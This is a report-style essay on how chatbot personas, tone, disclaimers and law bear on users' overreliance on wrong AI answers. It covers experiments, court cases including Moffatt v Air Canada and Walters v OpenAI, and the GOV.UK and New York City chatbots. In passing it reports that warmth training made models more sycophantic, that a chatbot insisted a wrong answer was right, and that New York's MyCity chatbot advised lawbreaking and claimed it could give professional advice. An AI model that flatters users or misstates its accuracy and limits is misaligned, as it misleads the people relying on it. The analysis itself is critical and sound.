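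Trust in an assistant may depend more on which mental abilities people attribute to it than on whether they attribute a mind to it at all. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found that people who attributed more intelligence to a language model took more of its advice, but those who attributed more feelings to it did not. This is also a correlation, but it fits the results of the multi-country experiment, in which the persona changed neither perceived intelligence nor trust. If trust depends on perceived intelligence, a persona that only seems less able to feel would do little to reduce overreliance.

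Two experiments bear on whether an assistant should call itself "I" or "the system", but neither settles the choice. Reani and colleagues describe work by Cohn and colleagues, who varied this wording along with other cues. People who saw the model as more humanlike rated its information as more accurate and saw less risk in being misinformed. These are again ratings, not decisions to accept an answer. Removing "I" could also make expressions of doubt less effective. The first-person doubt that Kim, Liao and colleagues tested seemed to work somewhat better than impersonal doubt, though that difference could be due to chance.

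### What a warm tone did to wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the third premise, because their experiment with planted errors also varied the chatbot's tone. Each of the 199 participants used either a warm or a neutral chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1. The researchers produced the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them, so that only the style would differ. Warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the subject further.

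The paper gives no percentages for how often each group agreed with the chatbot, but its statistical models estimate the change in the odds. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with the warm chatbot. The intervals below are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 | 0.030 |
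| Agreed with a right answer | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 | 0.057 |
| Agreed with any answer | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 | 0.077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 | 0.35 |

Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one. The interval runs from 52% to 80%, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to very large. Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

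Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth significantly increased agreement only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effects for right and wrong answers are almost the same, and their p-values happen to fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. A more cautious reading is that warmth makes people agree more in general, which would make its effect the opposite of a general warning's.

On that reading, warmth could be useful. Suppose an assistant gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and users of the neutral version accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Under the two odds ratios, users of the warm version would accept about 77 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The warm version would be worse only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might well be true of a hospital's assistant but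 not of a cinema's. If warmth affects only the acceptance of wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues suggest, it has no such benefit.

People seemed largely unaware of the effect. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven of the 199 mentioned its warmth. Three found it reassuring and four did not, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". So a customer survey would be a poor way to find out whether a friendly tone was causing overreliance.

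The experiment compared a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warmth of the warm version at 5.66 and that of the neutral version at 4.78. The results show what might happen if an organisation removed the praise and emojis, but not what would happen if it adopted a robotic style. The sample may also be unusual, because most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install a browser extension.

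### Who checked the answers

People who used the warm chatbot were not significantly more or less likely to check its answers by asking it a further question, consulting another AI source or visiting an ordinary website.

Checking depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. In the model of these visits, stable differences between people account for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors don't explain. Whether participants checked did not depend on the question or on whether the chatbot's answer was right.

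Trust was the strongest measured factor in whether people visited an ordinary website. Those whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about 93% lower odds of doing so. People were somewhat more likely to visit one if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Even those who checked rarely used the chatbot's source links, which accounted for only 1% of the ordinary pages that participants opened, although each question page also had a button for searching the web.

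The link between trust and agreement in this experiment supports the third premise. A trust score one standard deviation higher raised the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 0.71. Multiplying this by the 0.14 standard deviations calculated from the financial adviser experiment suggests that going from the most machine-like persona to the most humanlike one would raise the log-odds by about 0.10. That would turn a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer into about 52%. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two experiments measured different kinds of trust. The estimated effect of warmth was much larger, so either warmth does not work mainly through trust or the experiment overestimated its effect.

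A persona can also change the answers themselves. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) cites research in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing the answers in advance. An organisation that tells its live assistant to be friendlier should measure the error rate again, as well as users' reactions.

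### Why a robotic persona might be trusted more

A machine-like persona could increase overreliance through the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are more objective and less biased than people. Someone asking about a baggage limit may care more about getting an exact figure than about being understood, so a chatbot named bot#156 might seem a better source than one named David.

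*Shaping Opinion* (2026) uses this heuristic to explain why 91.3% of a pilot group found a debate between AI systems more truthful than human political debate. This is weak evidence about assistants, because politicians set a low standard for truthfulness and the pilot did not compare personas. The evidence from industrial automation is better. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* describes automation bias, in which operators defer too much to a machine even when other information contradicts it. Operators rarely think of these machines as social beings, so people can overrely on a system without attributing a mind to it.

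Tone may also affect how competent an adviser seems. Reani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which informal language made an adviser seem friendlier but less professional, and they suggest that in finance, a machine-like style may convey more competence. If so, removing small talk from a bank's AI assistant could make its wrong answers more convincing.

Other results count against a strong machine heuristic. In the multi-country experiment, participants did not rate the version with a robot emoji and a neutral tone as significantly more competent than the humanlike versions. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, American raters had less trust in the competence of a chatbot that said it was an AI, the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. The heuristic may apply to some topics, such as fees, and not to others, such as bereavement, but these experiments did not compare topics in this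 way.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments gave one group a deliberately artificial assistant and another a humanlike one, planted the same errors in both, and counted how many errors each group accepted. In March 2025, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* reported that there was little research on making language-model assistants seem more or less human. The claim that a robotic persona protects users from wrong answers therefore depends on the three-premise argument, and the main experimental support is a comparison of two tones.

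An organisation could run the missing test on its own assistant. It should keep the facts in each answer identical and vary the tone separately from the name and picture, since changing everything at once would not show which part mattered. Smaller effects require many more planted errors. Each group would need about 130 to detect a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 50%, but about 6,800 to detect a fall from 52.4% to 50%.

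Until someone runs such a test, tone deserves more attention than the name. There is little reason to expect a robot icon to make customers careful. An organisation for which errors have serious consequences has some reason to drop effusive praise from its assistant's replies, because the praise adds no information and may make wrong answers easier to accept.

### A robotic voice

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan suggest that all talking AI systems should pass their speech through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. It combines speech with a steady low tone. Schneier and Raghavan propose a standard frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20%. They argue that the effect is easy to add in real time, leaves the words intelligible and sounds robotic in any language.

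Schneier and Raghavan made the proposal because modern synthetic voices can pass for human, and they want listeners to know immediately that they are talking to a machine. This is a different problem from overreliance. Schneier and Raghavan do not expect fraudsters to comply, but hope that the large companies supplying most synthetic voices will. The effect would serve the same purpose as a spoken reminder that the caller is talking to an AI, without interrupting the call.

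A caller who knows that the voice is artificial may still believe a wrong refund deadline. Like a general disclaimer, the voice effect doesn't single out doubtful answers, and regular callers may stop noticing it. Because of the machine heuristic, the effect could also make figures sound more authoritative. Schneier and Raghavan's article includes no experiment on how the effect changes belief. The persona experiments by Schimmelpfennig, Reani, Yazan and their colleagues used text, so their results may not apply to speech.

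### A modest persona

A persona can also claim less expertise. The main experiment on this, reported in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), predates ChatGPT. Participants were asked to plan a trip with what they believed was an AI system. Trained customer-support workers actually wrote the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the system to each participant.

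Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", which suggested low competence. Others read that it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". A separate group of 80 people each read one description and rated how willing they were to try the system, without using it. All ratings are out of 5.

| Rating | Low claimed competence | High claimed competence |
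|---|---|---|
| Expected usability before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to adopt it after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try it, among people who had not used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

Khadpe and colleagues explain the results after use with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Users are pleasantly surprised when an assistant described as a toddler can book a hotel, and disappointed when one described as a travel professional lacks some information. In a second experiment with five descriptions, the toddler again did best, with a willingness to adopt of 4.42 compared with 3.35 for the trained professional. However, few people would have chosen the toddler before using it.

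The experiment did not measure whether modesty helps people catch errors. The hidden workers performed at a human level and had instructions to admit when they didn't know something, so participants had little reason to doubt what they read. Low expectations also made people more forgiving of gaps in the system's knowledge. This forgiveness helps an organisation keep its users, but people who forgive an assistant's limits can still believe its next answer.

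The result may also be out of date. People have now used capable chatbots themselves, so a bank that compared its assistant to a toddler would probably seem to be joking or offering a bad service. The comparison would also be inaccurate for an assistant that is right nine times in ten, and customers who believed it would reject many good answers.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent persona, then lowering their expectations once the conversation begins, for example with "I'm still learning how to best respond to questions like yours". This is a general disclaimer in the assistant's own voice, and it is vague about what to check. An airline's assistant could be more specific by introducing itself as a guide to fares and baggage and adding that it sometimes gets refund deadlines wrong.

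## What the law requires and what a disclaimer protects

Suppose an airline's assistant opens every chat with "I'm an AI guide to fares, and I sometimes get refund deadlines wrong". European Union law now requires the first part, the disclosure that customers are dealing with a machine. It doesn't generally require chatbots to include the second part, the warning about mistakes, but that warning may help the airline if a customer sues. Neither part settles who pays when a customer loses money because of a wrong deadline. Courts mostly decide that under older rules, such as those on negligence and defamation.

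### Identifying the AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must be clear, accessible and present from the start of the first interaction. Article 50 sets no interval for repeating the notice.

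The duty falls on the provider, which can be an organisation that did not build the assistant itself. A bank meets the Act's definition of a provider if it has a supplier develop an assistant and then puts it into service under the bank's own name. A company outside the EU can also meet the definition if people in the EU use its system's output.

A provider can leave out the notice if the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", according to the article's text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly, so an airline should not count on a robot icon or a name like bot#156 to replace the notice. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

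The EU did postpone other parts of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable a few days before August. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August | 2 December 2026 |
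| Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

All of Article 50 has applied since December 2026. The marks on generated content are for software to detect, and a customer reading a chat would not normally see them. The Omnibus also relaxed organisations' duty to ensure that employees working with AI know enough about it. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

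An identity notice such as "You are chatting with an AI" gives users no information about accuracy, because it is equally true whether the assistant errs in one answer in a thousand or one in two. The Commission expects the notice to help people judge how far to trust the content, but there is little evidence that it does. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner that only labelled the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. An organisation can therefore comply with this duty without reducing its customers' overreliance on the assistant.

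### Repeated reminders in New York and California

Two American states require some chatbots to repeat the notice. New York's law on AI companions, as enacted in 2025, requires one at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and another at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California's SB 243, from the same year, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human.

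Both laws cover companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, and exempt bots that a business uses only for customer service, so an airline's assistant would normally fall outside them. A charity or health service that offers a chatbot for emotional support has more reason to ask a lawyer whether the laws apply.

In an opinion paper from February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the usual argument for reminders, which is that people who remember that a chatbot has no feelings are less likely to become dependent on it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. They point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew that their companion was not human and became attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge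 or tease them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen their attachment.

The two researchers also think reminders could cause distress. Knowing that a chatbot is not a person saddens some users who get comfort from it, and a reminder might make an isolated user feel even more alone. In extreme cases, they warn, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its reality. They cite the final message of a young person who had expressed that wish.

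The evidence that these users already know they are talking to a machine is stronger than the evidence that reminders hurt them. Studies of awareness and attachment do not compare people who receive reminders with people who don't, and a single message is not enough to establish that a reminder played any part in a death. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts and are probably less risky when the conversation is less emotional. They want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

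Their argument also applies only to people who chose to talk to a chatbot. Someone who phones a clinic and hears a convincing synthetic voice may mistake it for a person, and a notice at the start of the call prevents that. This is a good reason to identify the assistant once, but a weaker reason to repeat the notice during the conversation.

### Why Air Canada had to pay

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim the bereavement fare after travelling, but it linked to a page that said they could not. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The airline later offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

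The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the dispute as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

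The link did not protect the airline either, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It therefore found Moffatt's reliance reasonable. Air Canada also cited the terms of its tariff (its conditions of carriage) but never supplied the relevant text, so the tribunal rejected this defence as unproven.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48. The award, including interest and tribunal fees, was C$812.02. That is trivial for an airline, but a chatbot can give the same wrong rule to everyone who asks. A thousand customers with the same loss would be owed about C$650,000 before interest and fees.

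Blanchard and colleagues cite the decision as evidence that disclosure gives an organisation only limited legal protection. It supports that conclusion indirectly, because it mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong, and as a small-claims ruling it does not bind other courts. Still, the tribunal's reasoning would make it harder for a company to rely on "check important info", which asks customers to do the double-checking that the tribunal thought unnecessary. Air Canada would have had a better argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page if a notice had said that the chatbot could not confirm refund rules and that the fare conditions prevail.

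### Why OpenAI did not

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia counted warnings in OpenAI's favour. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT produced a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the organisation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

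Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the main passages of the order. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The American think tank AEI adds that ChatGPT's replies had indicated it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period in which the case began. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that it was false.

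The court gave two other reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. First, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not challenge an expert who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Here too, the court counted the warnings in OpenAI's favor, as part of those efforts. Second, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

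For these reasons, Goldman thinks the case offers only limited guidance. He notes that if disclaimers alone could defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits would be pointless. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will always give warnings so much weight. As assistants become more accurate and people rely on them more at work, it becomes harder to argue that a reasonable reader would not believe them. A disclaimer may therefore protect an organisation less in court as its assistant improves.

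### What separates the two cases

Walters and Moffatt had to prove different things. Walters had to show that the person reading the answer would understand it as a statement of fact about him, so Riehl's doubts defeated his case. Moffatt, who both read the chatbot's answer and lost money, had to show that believing it was reasonable.

The subject of the answer matters too. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own rules to a customer who was about to pay it, and no one was better placed to get them right. OpenAI had no special knowledge of a lawsuit between other people. Most assistants that organisations provide are like Air Canada's because they answer questions about the organisation itself, such as a bank's fees or a ministry's benefits.

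The users also behaved differently. Riehl became skeptical, checked the answer and rejected it, which is what a fallibility signal is meant to make users do. Moffatt believed the answer and bought two tickets. In a case like Riehl's, the court is considering a warning given to someone who was not misled, whether or not the warning was the reason. The randomised trials of ChatGPT's notice found no detectable change in how much people followed its answers, so it is risky to assume that a typical customer who has seen such a notice will behave like Riehl.

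### Rulings since Walters

A Chinese court has also given weight to warnings. A student told a chatbot that its information about a university campus was wrong. The chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The student sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*.

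The court dismissed the claim. Cai explains in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that the court held that an AI is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. The court also held that the company would be liable only if it was at fault, and found no fault because the company had given warnings and taken safeguards against hallucination. The student had shown no actual harm either. Song and Wang date the ruling to December 2025, while the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026 and reports that the ruling is final because neither side appealed.

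Google was less successful in Germany. In LG München I (2026), a ruling of 28 May, Munich's regional court considered AI summaries that linked two publishing companies to scams and "subscription traps". The summaries carried an AI label, and readers could click link symbols beside individual passages to see sources. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protections for companies that merely host or find other people's material. It issued an injunction against most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results.

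The Munich court also found that the AI Act did not change the publishers' rights, because the Act only lets people complain to a regulator and leaves their other legal remedies intact. Complying with the Act's transparency rules therefore does not make a company immune from a claim about a false answer.

Other courts may not follow the Munich ruling. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) contrasts the ruling with one from Berlin four days later, in which the court declined to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements. The Berlin judges thought users understood that the summaries came from other people's websites. The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition.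 The Berlin reasoning offers little help to an insurer whose assistant answers from the insurer's own policies, because those answers don't come from other people's websites.

| Case | Who sued | What users saw | Financial loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, Canada, 2024 | The customer who asked | A link to the correct rule | C$650.88 | Airline liable |
| Walters, United States, 2025 | A person named in the answer | Repeated warnings | None | OpenAI not liable |
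| Hangzhou, China, 2025 or 2026 | The user who asked | Warnings | None shown | Company not liable |
| Munich, Germany, 2026 | Companies named in the answer | An AI label and source links | Not at issue, as they sought an injunction | Google liable, appeal planned |

In both cases where warnings helped the company, the claimant had no proven loss, so the company might well have won without the warnings. None of the four cases shows how a court would treat the claim that should worry an organisation most, from a customer who saw a clear warning, believed the answer anyway and lost money.

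### Professionals who did not check

Courts have been strict with lawyers who file citations invented by AI. Blanchard and colleagues list several examples. A New York federal court imposed sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. The next year, a court in British Columbia ordered a lawyer to pay costs and review all her files after she submitted cases invented by ChatGPT in a child custody dispute. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a more recent case, in which a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

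Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, had catalogued 1,434 worldwide by 14 May 2026. These cases show that awareness and general warnings have not stopped invented citations from reaching courts. The total is not enough to work out how often lawyers make this mistake, because there is no matching count of filings in which AI was used and the results were checked.

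Judges in these cases treat the error as the professional's failure to check, and do not accept the tool's unreliability as an excuse. A notice telling doctors, accountants or lawyers to check an assistant's answers will not excuse them if they don't, and it may count against them because it shows that they knew of the risk. An organisation that gives such staff an assistant therefore has to give them time to check its answers and sources to check them against.

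### Advertising that undercuts the warning

An organisation can also face legal action over how it advertises an assistant. DoNotPay, an American company, marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, objected that the company had no adequate evidence for this, and a final order in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The case was part of Operation AI Comply, which the commission announced in September 2024 to combat exaggerated claims about AI.

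Blanchard and colleagues point out that the same organisation often writes both the disclaimer and the advertising, and the advertising can suppress the skepticism the disclaimer is meant to create. If a bank promotes its assistant as "your expert financial adviser" and then puts "AI can make mistakes" in small grey letters under the chat box, the notice is a weak defence against a customer who believed the advertisement. The same applies to a persona that claims professional expertise. The organisation should remove any claims that contradict the disclaimer before writing it.

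### What an organisation can expect from a disclaimer

A disclaimer can help an organisation argue that it took reasonable care, though in Georgia and Hangzhou the companies could also point to technical work on reducing errors. It can also make it harder for a user to claim that believing the answer was reasonable, especially if the user saw and understood the warning and had a practical way to check. On that reasoning, a specific warning beside a refund rule should be stronger evidence than a general notice that the customer may never have seen.

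Even with a disclaimer, the chatbot is still part of the organisation, and its statements are still the organisation's own. The disclaimer will not satisfy Article 50 unless it also makes clear that the user is dealing with an AI. It is unlikely to excuse an error that the organisation knows about and leaves in place, because a warning does not correct the error.

Whether a company can go further and exclude liability in its terms and conditions depends on local consumer law, which often restricts what a business can exclude. An organisation should therefore get legal advice in each country where it offers the assistant. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not have to decide this question because Air Canada did not produce its terms.

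How a company handles complaints may matter more than the wording of its notice. The Munich publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. By the publishers' account, a search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Grünecker reads the ruling as suggesting that, after such a complaint, a company may have to check whether the sources support the disputed answer, even if the error is not obvious.

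An organisation therefore needs someone who can investigate a reported error and correct or block the answer quickly. It should also keep dated records of the answers, notices and policy pages that customers saw. Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's answer was part of the evidence against Air Canada.

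## Two government chatbots and how they present their limits

In 2023, the British government and New York City each let members of the public try a chatbot that answered questions about official rules. Both governments warned users that the answers could be wrong. By the summer of 2026, the British chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, was open to everyone with the government's app, while New York had taken its chatbot offline.

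### A warning that took several attempts

The Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to try an early version of a chatbot for GOV.UK, the British government's website, which has more than 11 million visitors a week. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of GOV.UK's credibility and the duty of care they associated with it. Experts found the answers they sampled were not accurate enough for such a site.

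GOV.UK Chat's designers first put a short text about possible errors on the start page, then tried a separate "before you start" page. Neither was effective enough, according to Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). They next put the warning in the chat as a series of messages, with time to read each one before the next appeared. Users then chose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

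Just under 80% of research participants now understood that GOV.UK Chat could give inaccurate information. This was much higher than in earlier tests, but the team had worded the question slightly differently then, which may explain part of the rise. The team had also changed both the content and the timing of the warning, so it is unclear which change helped. The click itself probably did little, judging by the pop-ups that writers had to acknowledge in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But the "tell me more" option at least lets people who don't understand the warning ask for more information.

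About one in five participants still didn't know the assistant could be wrong, and even those who did know could believe a wrong answer.

### Three misunderstandings

The research also revealed three mistaken beliefs among users:

- Answers would be wrong only if the user had asked the question badly.
- Answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK.
- If an answer was wrong, the user would notice.

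Users who blame their own questions for wrong answers are partly right, because most hallucinations in the early trial followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions. But a clear question can also get a wrong answer, and these users may reword the question instead of checking the reply. The team later made the assistant ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, which helps even users who ignore the warning.

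The second belief shows most clearly how a trusted brand can affect users. Those who hold it are extending their trust in pages that officials wrote to an answer that no official has read. Even if every passage GOV.UK Chat retrieves is correct, its answer can still leave out a condition or combine rules meant for different people.

The third belief removes any reason to check. It is also unrealistic, because people who ask about a rule usually don't know it well enough to recognise a mistake.

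In the new messages, the team explained hallucination and warned users that the assistant could present wrong information confidently. The team described these risks as common to all generative AI so that users would not see them as a fault specific to GOV.UK Chat. That description is accurate, but it doesn't tell users where this assistant tends to fail. The team's tests would support a more specific warning, such as "answers sometimes cover only part of your question".

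The help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), warns that AI tools can hallucinate, then reassures readers that this one "only uses GOV.UK guidance". This may reinforce some readers' belief that GOV.UK information can't be wrong.

### An official logo and an experimental label

The designers wanted GOV.UK Chat to look different from the rest of the website without damaging the brand. They tested several logos and styles, some deliberately provocative, and found that users took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. To show that the product was new and informal, the team added an avatar, animation, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental". Users said the colour yellow made it feel friendlier.

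The team avoided images of robots and magic because it thought they could obscure how the technology works. It preferred a friendly face and a clear explanation. This is the opposite of the plainly artificial persona discussed earlier, but the persona experiments provide little evidence that a robot would have made users more careful.

The crown encourages trust while the "experimental" label encourages doubt, and the published research doesn't show which affects people's beliefs more. The Government Digital Service could find out by planting errors in the chatbot's answers and showing the crown and GOV.UK name to one group and neutral branding to another. The current evidence that the brand makes people less careful comes from user research that didn't compare their decisions.

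Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports later feedback from users of the app version, who said it felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot. People may expect such a chatbot to be clumsy but truthful, in which case a fluent one would exceed their expectations of its ability without giving them reason to doubt its facts. The designers responded by trying not to overstate what the assistant could do.

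### Moving to the app

More than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions in two public pilots, and the assistant's accuracy score rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service then decided to release the assistant in the GOV.UK app, where small screens left less room for explanation. The designers removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages and cut the onboarding to three screens. One covers the assistant's purpose and scope, another reminds users that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources, and the last covers how the service uses their conversations.

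The web version used three messages to explain the technology and its possible errors, and the app condensed these into one. The designers say this lost no clarity, but they give no new comprehension figure. The earlier figure of just under 80% comes from the 2024 web version, so it may not hold for the app. A shorter warning is easier to read but has less room to correct three separate misunderstandings.

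The assistant appeared in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month, who had to opt in to use the chatbot, as Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

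### "Check this answer"

Each answer comes with links to the GOV.UK pages that the software used to write it. The developers first used this list to see which pages the system had selected as relevant. In tests, users followed the links when they wanted reassurance or more detail, so the team developed the list into a feature called "check this answer". The team also found that users saw the linked pages as a sign of credibility. The links may therefore help some users check answers while reassuring others who don't check, as in the experiments described earlier.

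Software screens each GOV.UK Chat answer first, but the user is the only person who reviews it before it can do harm. Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), an official record of how the tool works, says under "Human review" that users can see the source pages and that the service encourages them to verify the answer there.

The Government Digital Service analysed 4,764 user journeys in the web pilot. In its accounts of the pilots, the launch and the app's design, it reports that people valued the links, but not the share of answers for which they opened one. If one answer in ten fell short of the accuracy standard, the 15,000 questions before the launch would have produced up to 1,500 such answers, and the number for which users opened a link could vary widely. It would be about 15 at the rate Pew found for Google's summaries, or about 390 at the rate in Kim and colleagues'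 online experiment.

Some people may be unable to open the links. Computer Weekly reported that, according to the app's March 2026 accessibility statement, problems with external keyboards prevented some users from selecting links.

### What the research measured

Most participants understood the warning, and many people liked the assistant and its links, but the published results don't show whether anyone rejected a wrong answer. The web pilot included 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each. The team could have tested this by planting errors in some of those tasks, but it reports no such test.

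In the BIT trial with government web pages, participants with access to a chatbot answered fewer questions correctly overall than those without one, although they tended to find the task easier. Participants who used the chatbot did better than those who ignored it, but they may have been more engaged from the start.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The chatbot's page carried a warning that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content".

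In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It said employers could take workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers, all basic questions for the people the city built it to help.

The city responded with a more prominent warning, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The page now described the chatbot as "a beta product" and told visitors always to double-check its information and not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city had decided to leave it online. The chatbot continued to give false answers. When The Markup asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot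 said yes.

That answer contradicted the disclaimer on the same page. An organisation that adds a disclaimer should therefore also ask the assistant about its limits and check that the replies agree with the disclaimer.

Jonathan Soma, a professor of data journalism at Columbia University, said in an interview republished by Nieman Lab that it was "absurd" for New York to offer the tool as a trustworthy source and then add a small note asking people to double-check everything. Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council similarly asked, in a comment on the Government Digital Service's 2024 post, why anyone would risk credibility that had taken years to build. Kuba Bartwicki, GOV.UK's lead designer, replied that accuracy had consistently improved and that testing in the open would expose remaining problems. This is a reasonable defence of a limited trial, but New York had promised business owners trusted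 information from the start.

At a panel that same March, Kevin Kim, who ran the city's small business department, mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government". He also said that the chatbot had already "garnered trust". The case shows that an official name raises the standard of accuracy a chatbot has to meet, and that a stronger disclaimer doesn't help the chatbot meet it. It doesn't show that the city's name made people more likely to believe the chatbot, because nobody measured how many business owners followed its advice.

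### From beta test to closure

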